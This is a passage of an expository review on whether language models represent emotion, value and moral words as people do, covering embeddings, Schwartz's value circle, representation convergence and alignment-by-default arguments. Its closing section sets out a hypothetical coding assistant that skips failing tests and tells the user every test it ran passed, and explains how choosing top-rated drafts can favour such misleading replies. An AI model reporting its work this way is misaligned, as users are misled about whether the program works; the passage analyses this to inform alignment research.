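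### Why do models still mention so few feelings?

Models broadly agree with people about valence, which shows that a low concreteness rating doesn't by itself prevent agreement. This is compatible with the finding that models mention feelings and other internal states less than half as often as people do when they describe abstract nouns freely. To match people on the structure of emotions, a model has to place fear near panic and far from joy. It could do this correctly for all 171 emotions and still mention guilt or pride less often than people do when describing "duty", a word that doesn't name an emotion.

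One reason may be that only some tasks make emotion relevant from the start. Rating valence, answering a question about a face and responding to a story about grief all do, but listing the properties of "duty" does not.

The agreement about emotions is also fairly coarse. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups by their directions in Gemma 2. The groups were recognisable families of emotions, but about a third of the assignments changed when the sorting started from a different random point. This need not be a fault in the model, because people's emotion categories overlap too. But it makes these directions better evidence that Gemma separates guilt from joy than that it separates guilt from shame.

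## Do models organise value and moral words as people do?

Language models reproduce much of the structure that psychologists find in people's values. For example, they tend to treat power as close to achievement and opposed to concern for others. But researchers have mostly tested this with questionnaires about what people find important in life, so the results are only indirect evidence about words such as "fair" and "harm", which people use to judge particular acts.

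### Opposites

Word embeddings tend to place opposites such as "good" and "evil" close together. This is a serious fault for evaluative words, because "fair" and "unfair" share a topic and differ only in the judgement. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up the nearest neighbours of several words in GloVe, before and after a repair:

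| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |

These aren't moral words, but moral opposites share contexts in the same way.

For the repair, Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. They then adjusted the embeddings to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

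- for each pair of opposites, their cosine similarity, if it is above 0
- for each pair of synonyms, 1 minus their cosine similarity
- for each pair of words that started out very close, any fall in their cosine similarity

Suppose "fair" has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with "unfair" and 0.6 with "just". The first pair adds 0.7 to the total penalty and the second adds 0.4, so the program moves "fair" and "unfair" apart and "fair" and "just" closer together. The third penalty keeps the rest of the embedding roughly as it was. The program stops separating opposites once their cosine similarity reaches 0, the usual value for unrelated words. A repaired embedding may therefore treat "fair" and "unfair" much like "fair" and "banana", rather than placing them at opposite ends of a scale from good to bad.

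The repair raised GloVe's correlation with people's ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.41 to 0.58. Using WordNet's opposites alone raised it to 0.52, and using the synonyms alone raised it to 0.46. The gain from opposites makes it more plausible that ratings of feeling improved word2vec partly by separating opposites.

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that the original repair method moves each pair of words without considering how close they are to other words. Its own method, Attract-Repel, compares each pair with other words as it moves them.

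Current models still have the problem when words are compared by cosine similarity. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, opposites, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words. In the middle layers of all three models, synonyms and opposites had almost the same cosine similarities. They then put each pair into sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the relation from the model's internal activity. In Llama, the probe's accuracy on opposites was 91% on average across layers and 98% in the best layer. Its accuracy on synonyms was lower, at 72% on average and 74% in the best layer.

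Llama's activity therefore encodes whether two words are synonyms or opposites, although its cosine similarities barely reflect this. Some opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest", differ only by a prefix, which may have made them easier to recognise. Large language models also do well at the separate task of identifying which words are good, since their valence ratings closely match people's.

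Systems that rely on embeddings still have trouble separating opposites. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) grouped millions of Turkish words by meaning in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Requiring a higher similarity often failed to keep opposites out of the same group, so they had to train a separate classifier on 843,000 labelled pairs. The same problem limits what researchers can learn from a word's neighbours. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) examines the nearest neighbours of value words for hints of how a model understands them. If "unfair" were among the nearest neighbours of "fair", this would show only that the two words appear in similar contexts.

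### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives across many situations. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), Schwartz's original theory identified ten of them, using a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries had answered. The theory arranges the values in a circle:

| Broad group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
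| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people close to one), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) |

After universalism, the circle returns to self-direction. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, while values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz compares the circle to the colour wheel because each value shades into the next. A later version divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones.

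The circle comes from correlations between people's answers. Suppose four people rate three values from 1 to 6:

| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Conformity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Self-direction correlates with stimulation at 0.8 and with conformity at −1, while stimulation and conformity correlate at −0.8. Researchers calculate these correlations for every pair of values, then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places values with higher correlations closer together. With real data from many countries, the values form a rough circle on this map.

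The circle describes which priorities tend to go together in people, not what the words mean. Someone could know what "tradition" means without knowing that people who value it rarely value excitement. A model that reproduces the circle has therefore learned something about people's priorities as well as about words.

### Do models' answers follow the circle?

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to itself. Each model answered all 57 items 300 times with each of five prompts. The researchers compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

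They drew one map from the models' answers and one from people's, then fitted the first to the second. The table gives the sum of the squared distances that remained between the two maps, so a lower score means a closer match. These results are for temperature 0, the setting at which a model's answers vary least.

| Model | Questionnaire only | A name | Age, gender, job and hobby | A persona the model invented | A value to hold |
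|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

When given only the questionnaire, the models matched people badly. This doesn't show that they misunderstand values, because correlations need variation, and a model that gives nearly the same answers 300 times is like one person taking the test repeatedly. Rozen and colleagues found that the models either varied very little or answered inconsistently, and concluded that a model can't be treated as an individual with a coherent set of values.

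The last prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The model rated that value highest and its neighbours on the circle almost as high. Ratings fell steadily towards the opposite side of the circle in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where the pattern was less regular. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models must have supplied its relations to the others.

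This is good evidence that models have learned which priorities tend to go together, but weaker evidence that they learned it from how people talk and behave, because Schwartz's theory is famous and their training text probably included descriptions of the circle. The prompt also spreads the simulated people evenly around the circle, which makes its shape easier to recover. But GPT-4 did almost as well (0.25 against 0.23) with personas it invented, such as brief descriptions of someone's job and interests, which don't directly assign a value.

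Differences between models show a similar opposition. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derives five new value dimensions from models' output and correlates them with Schwartz's values. One of the five is risk-taking:

| Schwartz value | Correlation with risk-taking |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 |
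| Achievement | 0.24 |
| Power | 0.16 |
| Security | −0.78 |
| Conformity | −0.72 |
| Tradition | −0.57 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 |

The values are listed in the order of Schwartz's circle. The correlations fall from openness to self-enhancement, are strongly negative for conservation, and return to about zero at benevolence, much as the theory predicts. The paper instead stresses that another of its dimensions, rationality, correlates only weakly with all of Schwartz's values, and takes this as a sign that models' values diverge from people's. However, Schwartz's list doesn't include rationality, so the correlations might be just as weak in people.

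### Does the circle appear inside models?

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested embeddings of the same 57 items instead of asking a model to answer them. The raw embeddings had few negative correlations, which are needed to place values on opposite sides. Pellert and colleagues attribute this to features that all the items share, such as their wording. To remove these features, they subtracted the items' average embedding from each item's embedding, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions.

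Subtracting the average embedding from each item's embedding can change cosine similarities completely. For example, if items about independence and obedience have the embeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.92 before the subtraction and −1 after it. Words with opposite meanings may also have similar embeddings because what they share outweighs their differences.

Subtracting the average always produces some negative similarities, because the remaining numbers add up to zero, so the test is whether the model opposes the same values that people do. For the best of five embedding models, the similarities between the 19 values had a correlation of 0.74 with those from people across the 171 pairs. The map of these similarities was roughly circular, with universalism and power on opposite sides, as in the human data.

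A model can achieve some of this agreement just by matching similar wording. Three of the 19 values (concern, nature and tolerance) were split from a single original value, universalism, and a model can place them together because their items are worded alike. The score would be more informative if Pellert and colleagues had also reported it without pairs from the same original value. They also tested whole sentences, so the single words "tolerance" and "power" might not be arranged in the same way.

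Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circle in the activity of Qwen2.5 7B. For each of the ten values, they had another model sort Qwen's replies to real users' questions into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. They then took the difference between Qwen's average activity for the two sets as the direction for that value. They did this with and without instructing Qwen in the prompt to prioritise the value, and kept what the two directions had in common.

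On a two-dimensional map, the directions formed clusters that matched Schwartz's broad groups. The four groups fit his theoretical circle with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. If this figure is based on one point per group, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can rotate, flip and rescale the map to improve the fit. Four random points would then fit the corners of a square with an average R² of 0.5, and would exceed 0.6 about a third of the time. Han and colleagues also report that the ten separate values matched the circle better than random arrangements did. This is stronger evidence, because ten points are less likely to match by chance.

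### Ratings of moral words

Ratings test single words more directly, but the best data on morality are averaged with data on other dimensions. Chlapanis and colleagues report only the average correlation across morality, emotion, thought and polarity, which was 0.79 for the best model. This doesn't show whether models match people on morality, because that model's correlation for morality could be about 0.45 if the other three averaged 0.90, or about 0.93 if they averaged 0.74.

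Even a high correlation for morality could come from easy distinctions, such as between "murder" and "table". It also wouldn't show which words a model rates as good, because the scale doesn't measure goodness. A better test would use only evaluative words and collect ratings of how bad each one is. The ratings could show whether a model, like people, puts "cruel" as worse than "unfair", and "unfair" as worse than "rude".

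None of these studies compares value words with concrete nouns on the same task, so it is unclear whether models match people less closely on value words than on objects. Studdiford and colleagues compare emotion words with objects, but this doesn't answer the question for value words. The many comparisons of abstract and concrete nouns don't answer it either, because words such as "method" and "quantity" are abstract but not evaluative.

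### Meaning, prediction and conduct

A model can succeed or fail with a word like "fair" in at least three ways. Suppose two people paint a fence for £60, and one of them does two thirds of the work. Some people would call it fair to pay each of them £30, while others would prefer to pay £40 to the one who did more and £20 to the other.

- Meaning: the model knows that "fair" is close to "just" and opposed to "biased", and that it concerns how people treat one another.
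- Prediction: the model can estimate how many people would call the equal split fair.
- Conduct: the model divides the money fairly when it is in charge of paying.

A person or program can understand the word "fair", predict what people will judge fair, or act fairly without doing all three. A swindler may understand the word perfectly and predict people's judgements very well, because a fraud works best when it looks fair. A simple program that always pays people in proportion to their work may act fairly in most people's eyes without representing the word at all. A score for one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

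| Study | What the researchers measured | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Mrkšić and colleagues; Diera and Scherp | Which words are synonyms or opposites | Meaning |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | How strongly nouns relate to morality | Meaning |
| Pellert and colleagues | How similar descriptions of values are | Meaning |
| Rozen and colleagues | Which values a simulated person holds | Prediction, but of priorities and not of cases |
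| Han and colleagues | Activity when a model's replies express a value | Meaning, with some evidence on conduct |

Only a few of the results concern behaviour. Han and colleagues strengthened the value directions in Qwen while it played text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Strengthening the power direction made the model seek power and break moral rules more often, while strengthening the benevolence direction reduced both. The directions can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it says about itself. But this was an intervention in a game, so it doesn't show how much the directions guide the model's ordinary behaviour.

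*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares how values relate to behaviour in people and in models prompted to hold particular values. For example, people who value benevolence might help others more often. If a model reproduces such links, it can simulate people consistently, but this would not show how it behaves when nobody has assigned it a value, or whether it treats people well.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories in several languages. This is a closer test of whether models can predict particular judgements than a questionnaire or a rating of a single word, because drawing a moral requires connecting a value to a specific situation. But drawing the lesson that cheating is wrong is easier than deciding whether a borderline act counts as cheating.

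### Whose values?

If a model reproduces Schwartz's circle, we still know almost nothing about whose priorities it shares. All three correlations, and the map, would stay the same if four people in another country gave the same answers as Ana, Ben, Chen and Dina but each rated conformity one point higher. Two societies can therefore have the same circle even if one cares much more about conformity. A model could match the circle perfectly and still give conformity a weight that neither society would accept.

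To compare priorities, Rozen and colleagues correlated the models' rankings of values with a ranking based on all 49 cultural groups. The correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. Most models ranked benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, as people in most societies do, so a model can score well against nearly any country by placing these two values correctly. Countries differ more in how their people order the other values, and the pooled ranking averages out these differences.

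Pellert and colleagues also pooled their human data, which came from 49 countries. They suggest comparing the embeddings with each country separately. This would show whether the embeddings, which have a correlation of 0.74 with the pooled data, match some countries more closely than others.

When models answer as themselves, their answers tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to reject power and achievement, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). This could reflect the values most common in their training text, or later training to be helpful and harmless. Either way, people who care most about success and ambition would share fewer of these values than others would.

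The story morals in *Lessons Without Borders?* suggest that language models can under-represent less common values. Another language model tagged each moral with the Schwartz values it expressed. Values that were common in people's morals, such as security and benevolence, were even more common in the models' morals, while rarer ones, including power, achievement and hedonism, appeared less often than in people's. A second tagging model ranked these differences in the same order, so they don't seem to depend on the choice of tagger. But both taggers were language models and may share a tendency to detect values that other models state explicitly.

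A model of this kind could look accurate if researchers checked only the most common moral for each story. *Teaching Values to Machines* cites a similar finding, that models' default behaviour tends to match the majority of a population.

Word embeddings also miss some cultural differences. De Deyne, Cabana and colleagues, in *A Cross-linguistic Study into the Contribution of Affective Connotation*, asked speakers of English, Rioplatense Spanish and Mandarin Chinese how related words were. Valence was one of the main factors organising both concrete and abstract words in all three languages. But abstract words also had connotations specific to each culture, as the researchers had predicted. Embeddings only partly captured these connotations and people's similarity judgements in general.

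*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers a way to compare models with groups of people on the same scales. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. Each question counts for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. For example, calling obedience an important quality in a child might count towards conformity and against self-direction. Adding up the answers gives ten scores for each model or person, and researchers can then average people's scores by country, age or any other trait in the survey. The comparison depends on how the researchers link questions to values, and a question about obedience may not measure quite the same thing in every country.

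Researchers could use the same method to study political groups, whose members may disagree about "fair" even when they share a language. Progressives and conservatives could each rate a list of moral words and judge a set of cases, such as how to divide the money for the fence. If a model matched only one group's ratings but both groups' judgements, its concept of fairness would be less partisan than its ratings suggest. If it matched both groups' ratings but only one group's judgements, the disagreement would not show in the ratings.

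## Does optimism based on objects extend to the concepts that AI alignment needs?

Some researchers hope that alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, will be easier than it looks because models pick up human concepts on their own. The evidence for this is stronger for objects than for concepts such as harm, consent and fairness. Not every disagreement between models and people about these concepts is dangerous, and the worst ones are about which cases a word covers. Even a model that understands a word perfectly may not act on that understanding.

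### The optimistic argument

A detailed version of the argument comes from John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth is an independent researcher who works on formal theories of abstraction, according to AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview. The essay asks whether AI could end up aligned if developers simply carried on with current methods. The argument has four steps:

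1. Many different systems that learn to predict the world arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". This is the natural abstraction hypothesis.
2. Human values are among these concepts, or are a property of one of them, as branching patterns are a property of trees.
3. A model trained to predict will therefore contain a simple representation of human values, such as a direction in its internal activity.
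4. Later training on human feedback only has to point the model's behaviour at this representation. It doesn't have to teach values from scratch.

On this view, a natural abstraction keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far from it. The exact position of a cell in a leaf has some effect on the air around it, but other disturbances soon mask that effect. An observer who knows that the thing is a tree, however, can infer a lot about trees elsewhere. Any system with limited memory that has to predict distant events benefits from keeping this summary, and researchers have found units in neural networks that respond to trees.

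Wentworth argues that values could be natural abstractions even if evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb, because evolution produced trees in the same way and "tree" is still a natural abstraction.

Wentworth gives a 70% chance that models trained to predict will contain a simple representation of human values, and only a 10–20% chance that later training will use it if they do. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which fits Wentworth's overall estimate of about a 10% chance of success in the short term. The long-term estimate is about half that. Even in this optimistic argument, success is unlikely, mostly because later training is unlikely to use the representation.

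### Do different models converge?

Researchers have tested the first step the most. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are like those shadows in that both come from the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover much the same structure. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase as models learn more tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

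"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. For each picture, it measured the fraction of nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a beagle closest to photographs of a wolf and a cat, and a language model places the beagle's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a kennel. They share one neighbour out of two, so the score is 0.5. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with vision models.

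Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who has advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He points out in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what people encounter is hard to translate. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models that learn from different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. This limit is more serious for consent than for colour, because a photograph can show a patient signing a form but not whether anyone explained the risks.

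Part of the apparent convergence may also come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

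To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. This gives a threshold that chance alone rarely exceeds. The corrected score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.60 and 0.08/0.48, both about 0.17, so the apparent gain from size disappears. In real data, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the whole arrangement of items, but left it near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between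 them.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between items converge even across the whole set, but that convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

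Even if models' representations converged completely, that would not settle what their concepts refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations do not by themselves show that models have found a single underlying reality, and relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If honest answers in the training data are nearly always convincing too, an internal pattern that responds to them could stand for "honest", for "convincing" or for "honest or convincing". Two models could therefore share exactly the same pattern and both have the wrong concept.

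Alignment needs models' concepts to converge with people's, but models can converge on concepts that differ from people's. When 21 models described abstract words freely, their answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Even if two systems place the same words near each other, that is weak evidence that they draw a concept's boundaries in the same place. Both may place "white lie" next to "exaggeration" but disagree about whether either is deception.

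### How good is the evidence from objects?

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the odd-one-out task with 1,854 objects. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and gave Gemini Pro Vision photographs. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged in an earlier study. The researchers then summarised each set of choices with 66 dimensions, such as how much an object has to do with animals or food.

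The broad categories matched well. A simple program that used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories was right 83% of the time with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. That threshold is fairly low, because at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

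People and the models differed mainly on what objects look like. People had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black" that both models lacked, and they relied more on colour and shape than the models did. The researchers also tested every possible triplet of 48 objects. On these, the similarities from two newer models correlated with people's at 0.51 (Llama 3.1, text only) and 0.70 (Qwen2-VL, which also takes images). Models therefore agree with people about objects, but far from completely, and this agreement is better evidence that models separate tools from animals than that they compare two tools as people do.

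Measurements of object concepts can also depend on the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used words for 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating pairs for similarity. They built a map of the 30 words from each task, then measured how much of the variation in distances between words on one map was explained by the distances on another.

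| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and pair ratings | 84% | Less than half |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 72% | Less than half |

The human maps were similar to one another even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other judgments came from English speakers in the United States. GPT-3's maps differed much more from one another. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a stable core of concepts across many tasks, while a language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text.

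GPT-3 is an old model, and most of its inconsistency came from its pair ratings, which accounted for only 14–51% of the variation in the human maps. Its features and triplets each accounted for 69–89%. Later results suggest that some of this inconsistency disappears in larger models, as it did in the Qwen models that Linhardt and colleagues tested. But Du and colleagues found that the similarities from a model's choices and those from its internal activity had a correlation of only 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL.

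This inconsistency matters for safety because people use models in a different format from the one developers test. A model might classify a misleading reply as deceptive but fail to apply the same concept when writing its own replies. Repeating the three tasks with "harm", "consent" and "fairness" would show whether models use these concepts less consistently than "hammer" and "lizard".

### From "tree" to "consent"

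Almost any learner can find the boundaries of a tree. Its parts grow, sway and die together, so it is useful to treat them as one thing. Consent lacks such boundaries, since two patients may sign the same form with the same pen when only one of them heard the risks and was free to refuse. Whether this difference matters depends on people's rules, which vary between countries and change over time. A system that learned only from physical events would have little reason to separate consent from non-consent where people do.

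Consent could still count as a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense. Whether a patient consented helps to predict complaints, lawsuits and whether the patient comes back, so the concept carries information that matters far away. But it does so only where people have a practice of asking for consent. A society that accepted a husband's agreement in place of his wife's would give a learner a different but equally useful concept of consent. Dependence on human practice doesn't always make a meaning unstable, though. The meaning of "week" depends entirely on human practice, yet Thompson and colleagues compared 41 languages and found that words for times and numbers were among the best matched.

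A stronger reply is that language models learn from text, not directly from physical events. Their training data contain court rulings, medical guidelines and arguments between friends about what counts as consent, which is a good reason to expect them to agree with people about abstract words. But if models agree with people about hammers because the structure of the world leads learners to that concept, the agreement may not extend to consent. If they agree because they learned the concept from people's writing, the agreement may extend quite well, but then it is not evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

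The difference could matter for later systems. Concepts that the structure of the world favours should survive in a system that learns mainly by trial and error, but those a model has copied from human text might drift if further training rewards something else.

Models rate abstract words much as people do, which fits the explanation that models can learn what these words mean from text. They match people less well when describing the words freely, which suggests that they don't use everything they have learned from text in the way people do. However, a model may not need to think of the same things as people to act well.

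Text also contains people's disagreements. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what a judge, a striking worker and a swindler would each call fair. It may therefore contain many sets of values, and training has to select among them. Wentworth's comparison with branching patterns leaves out this difficulty, because nobody has to choose between the way oaks branch and the way pines do. Models match some people's priorities better than others', so the choice of values affects whom an AI system serves.

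It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the things people care about, such as health, pain and friendship, may be natural abstractions even if the right balance among them is not. A model could then accurately represent how a medical treatment affects a patient's health and freedom, but people would still have to specify how to weigh one against the other.

### Are shared concepts necessary?

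In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about how, because they understand volume differently. Their disagreement looks moral even though it comes from a concrete concept.

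*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the argument a mathematical form. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard she could reach through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

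Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. She would go to the restaurant if she preferred it (probability 0.5), or if she preferred the bakery but did not know about the building (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). After seeing her go to the restaurant, the observer should put the chance that she prefers it at 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. An observer who ignored the possibility that she did not know about the building would put it at 100%.

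The researchers also use a limit, which they take from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues, on how much worse an AI system's behaviour could be if it ignored such gaps in a person's understanding:

largest loss = *γ* × *R* / (1 − *γ*)² × mismatch

Here *R* is the largest possible reward for one step, *γ* is how much the next step counts compared with the current one, and the mismatch measures how far the person's expectations differ from what happens, on a scale from 0 to 2. With *R* = 1, *γ* = 0.9 and a mismatch of 2, the formula gives a limit of 180, but total reward can only range from −10 to 10, so no loss can exceed 20. The formula is therefore informative only when the mismatch is small, and the argument that losses can be large has to rely on examples.

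They built one in which simulated people walked through mazes, and some did not realise that light blue squares were gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred a pink goal but could reach it without the gaps in only one of three mazes. A program that considered only preferences concluded confidently that the person preferred the yellow goal. A program that also considered whether the person knew about the gaps got it right, as did 70% of 100 human participants. Across four cases, the second program's conclusions correlated with people's at 0.97 and the first program's at 0.76, although four cases are very few for a correlation.

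The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. The successful program did not share the simulated person's concepts, because its model of the maze included the gaps and the person's did not. It needed instead an accurate idea of how the person understood the maze. An AI system might similarly respect a patient's idea of consent without having the same idea itself, as an anthropologist can follow the rules of a religion without believing in it. The test also used walls and gaps, which have clear edges, so it shows little about how hard it is to learn someone's concept of fairness.

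In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested moral concepts more directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated how similar the actions in each pair were. Other participants rated every action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including fairness, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people for each scale.

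A simple learning program then chose among these actions and received a reward based on people's ratings. It estimated each action's value from the values of similar actions, using similarities from one of 20 language models. After 1,000 rounds with 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

A simplified example shows why similarity matters. Suppose the program has learned that people rate the morality of stealing a quarter at 5 and paying for a coffee at 80, and it now has to estimate a rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the model gives similarity weights of 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, the estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. If the weights are instead 0.3 and 0.7, because taxi rides and coffee are both services people pay for, the estimate is 57.5, and the program may well cheat the driver.

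The table shows the results for the 25 new actions on five of the scales. For comparison, the researchers also ran the program with similarities from people and with similarities based only on the length of each description. The last column gives the correlation between how closely a language model agrees with people about similarity and the program's average reward when it uses that model's similarities.

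| Scale | Average reward with people's similarities | Average reward with similarities in length | Correlation across language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 71 | 52 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 60 | 39 | 0.60 |
| Compassion | 58 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Honesty | 72 | 48 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 85 | 51 | 0.35 |

Human-like similarities therefore helped the program apply values to new cases. They did not help it learn which new actions people consider difficult, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. The very small p-values make the correlations look more certain than they are, because Wynn and colleagues seem to have calculated them over many runs of the same 20 models, and runs of one model are not independent evidence.

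A further experiment suggests that a model's similarity ratings don't always need to match people's. Nine chat models, including GPT-4, chose actions directly after seeing the rewards for earlier choices. All averaged fewer than three immoral actions per run, and most averaged fewer than one, although GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.40. A model's average reward was only weakly related to how closely its ratings matched people's (a correlation of 0.1), partly because almost all the models did so well. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Their results leave open whether a capable model needs them at all, at least for actions as clear-cut as theft.

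### One instruction: "do not deceive the user"

Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant not to deceive the user. The assistant writes a program and runs 40 of its 50 tests, skipping the ten it expects to fail. When the user asks whether the program is ready, the assistant replies that every test it ran passed. The reply is true, but most users would take it to mean that the program works.

The assistant and the user could disagree about "deceive" in several ways:

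| Disagreement | Example | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | The user thinks of betrayal, while the assistant lists "lie", "trick" and "mislead" | Little, if the assistant still recognises deception |
| Strength of the rating | The assistant rates deception as mildly bad and the user as very bad | Some, when honesty conflicts with another goal, such as pleasing the user |
| A boundary that is too wide | The assistant counts every omission as deception | Long answers full of unnecessary detail |
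| A boundary that is too narrow | The assistant counts only false statements | The user releases a faulty program |
| A contested case | People disagree about whether kind words for a bad first novel are deceptive | Any fixed rule will seem wrong to some users |

The boundary that is too narrow causes the most harm here, and overall agreement can easily hide it. Suppose people and the assistant judge 1,000 replies and agree on 980 clear cases. People consider the other 20 deceptive, but the assistant accepts 15 of them. Agreement is 98.5%, yet the assistant is wrong about three quarters of the cases where the instruction would have mattered.

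The danger grows when a system searches for the best reply. Suppose it drafts 100 replies, and one is misleading in a way that its concept of deception doesn't cover. If it picked at random, the user would have a 1% chance of getting that reply. But if it picks the draft that users are likely to rate highest, it may well pick the misleading one, because users would rather hear "every test passed" than "I skipped ten tests". A small error in the concept can therefore have a large effect on the system's behavior, and typical cases would give little warning of it.

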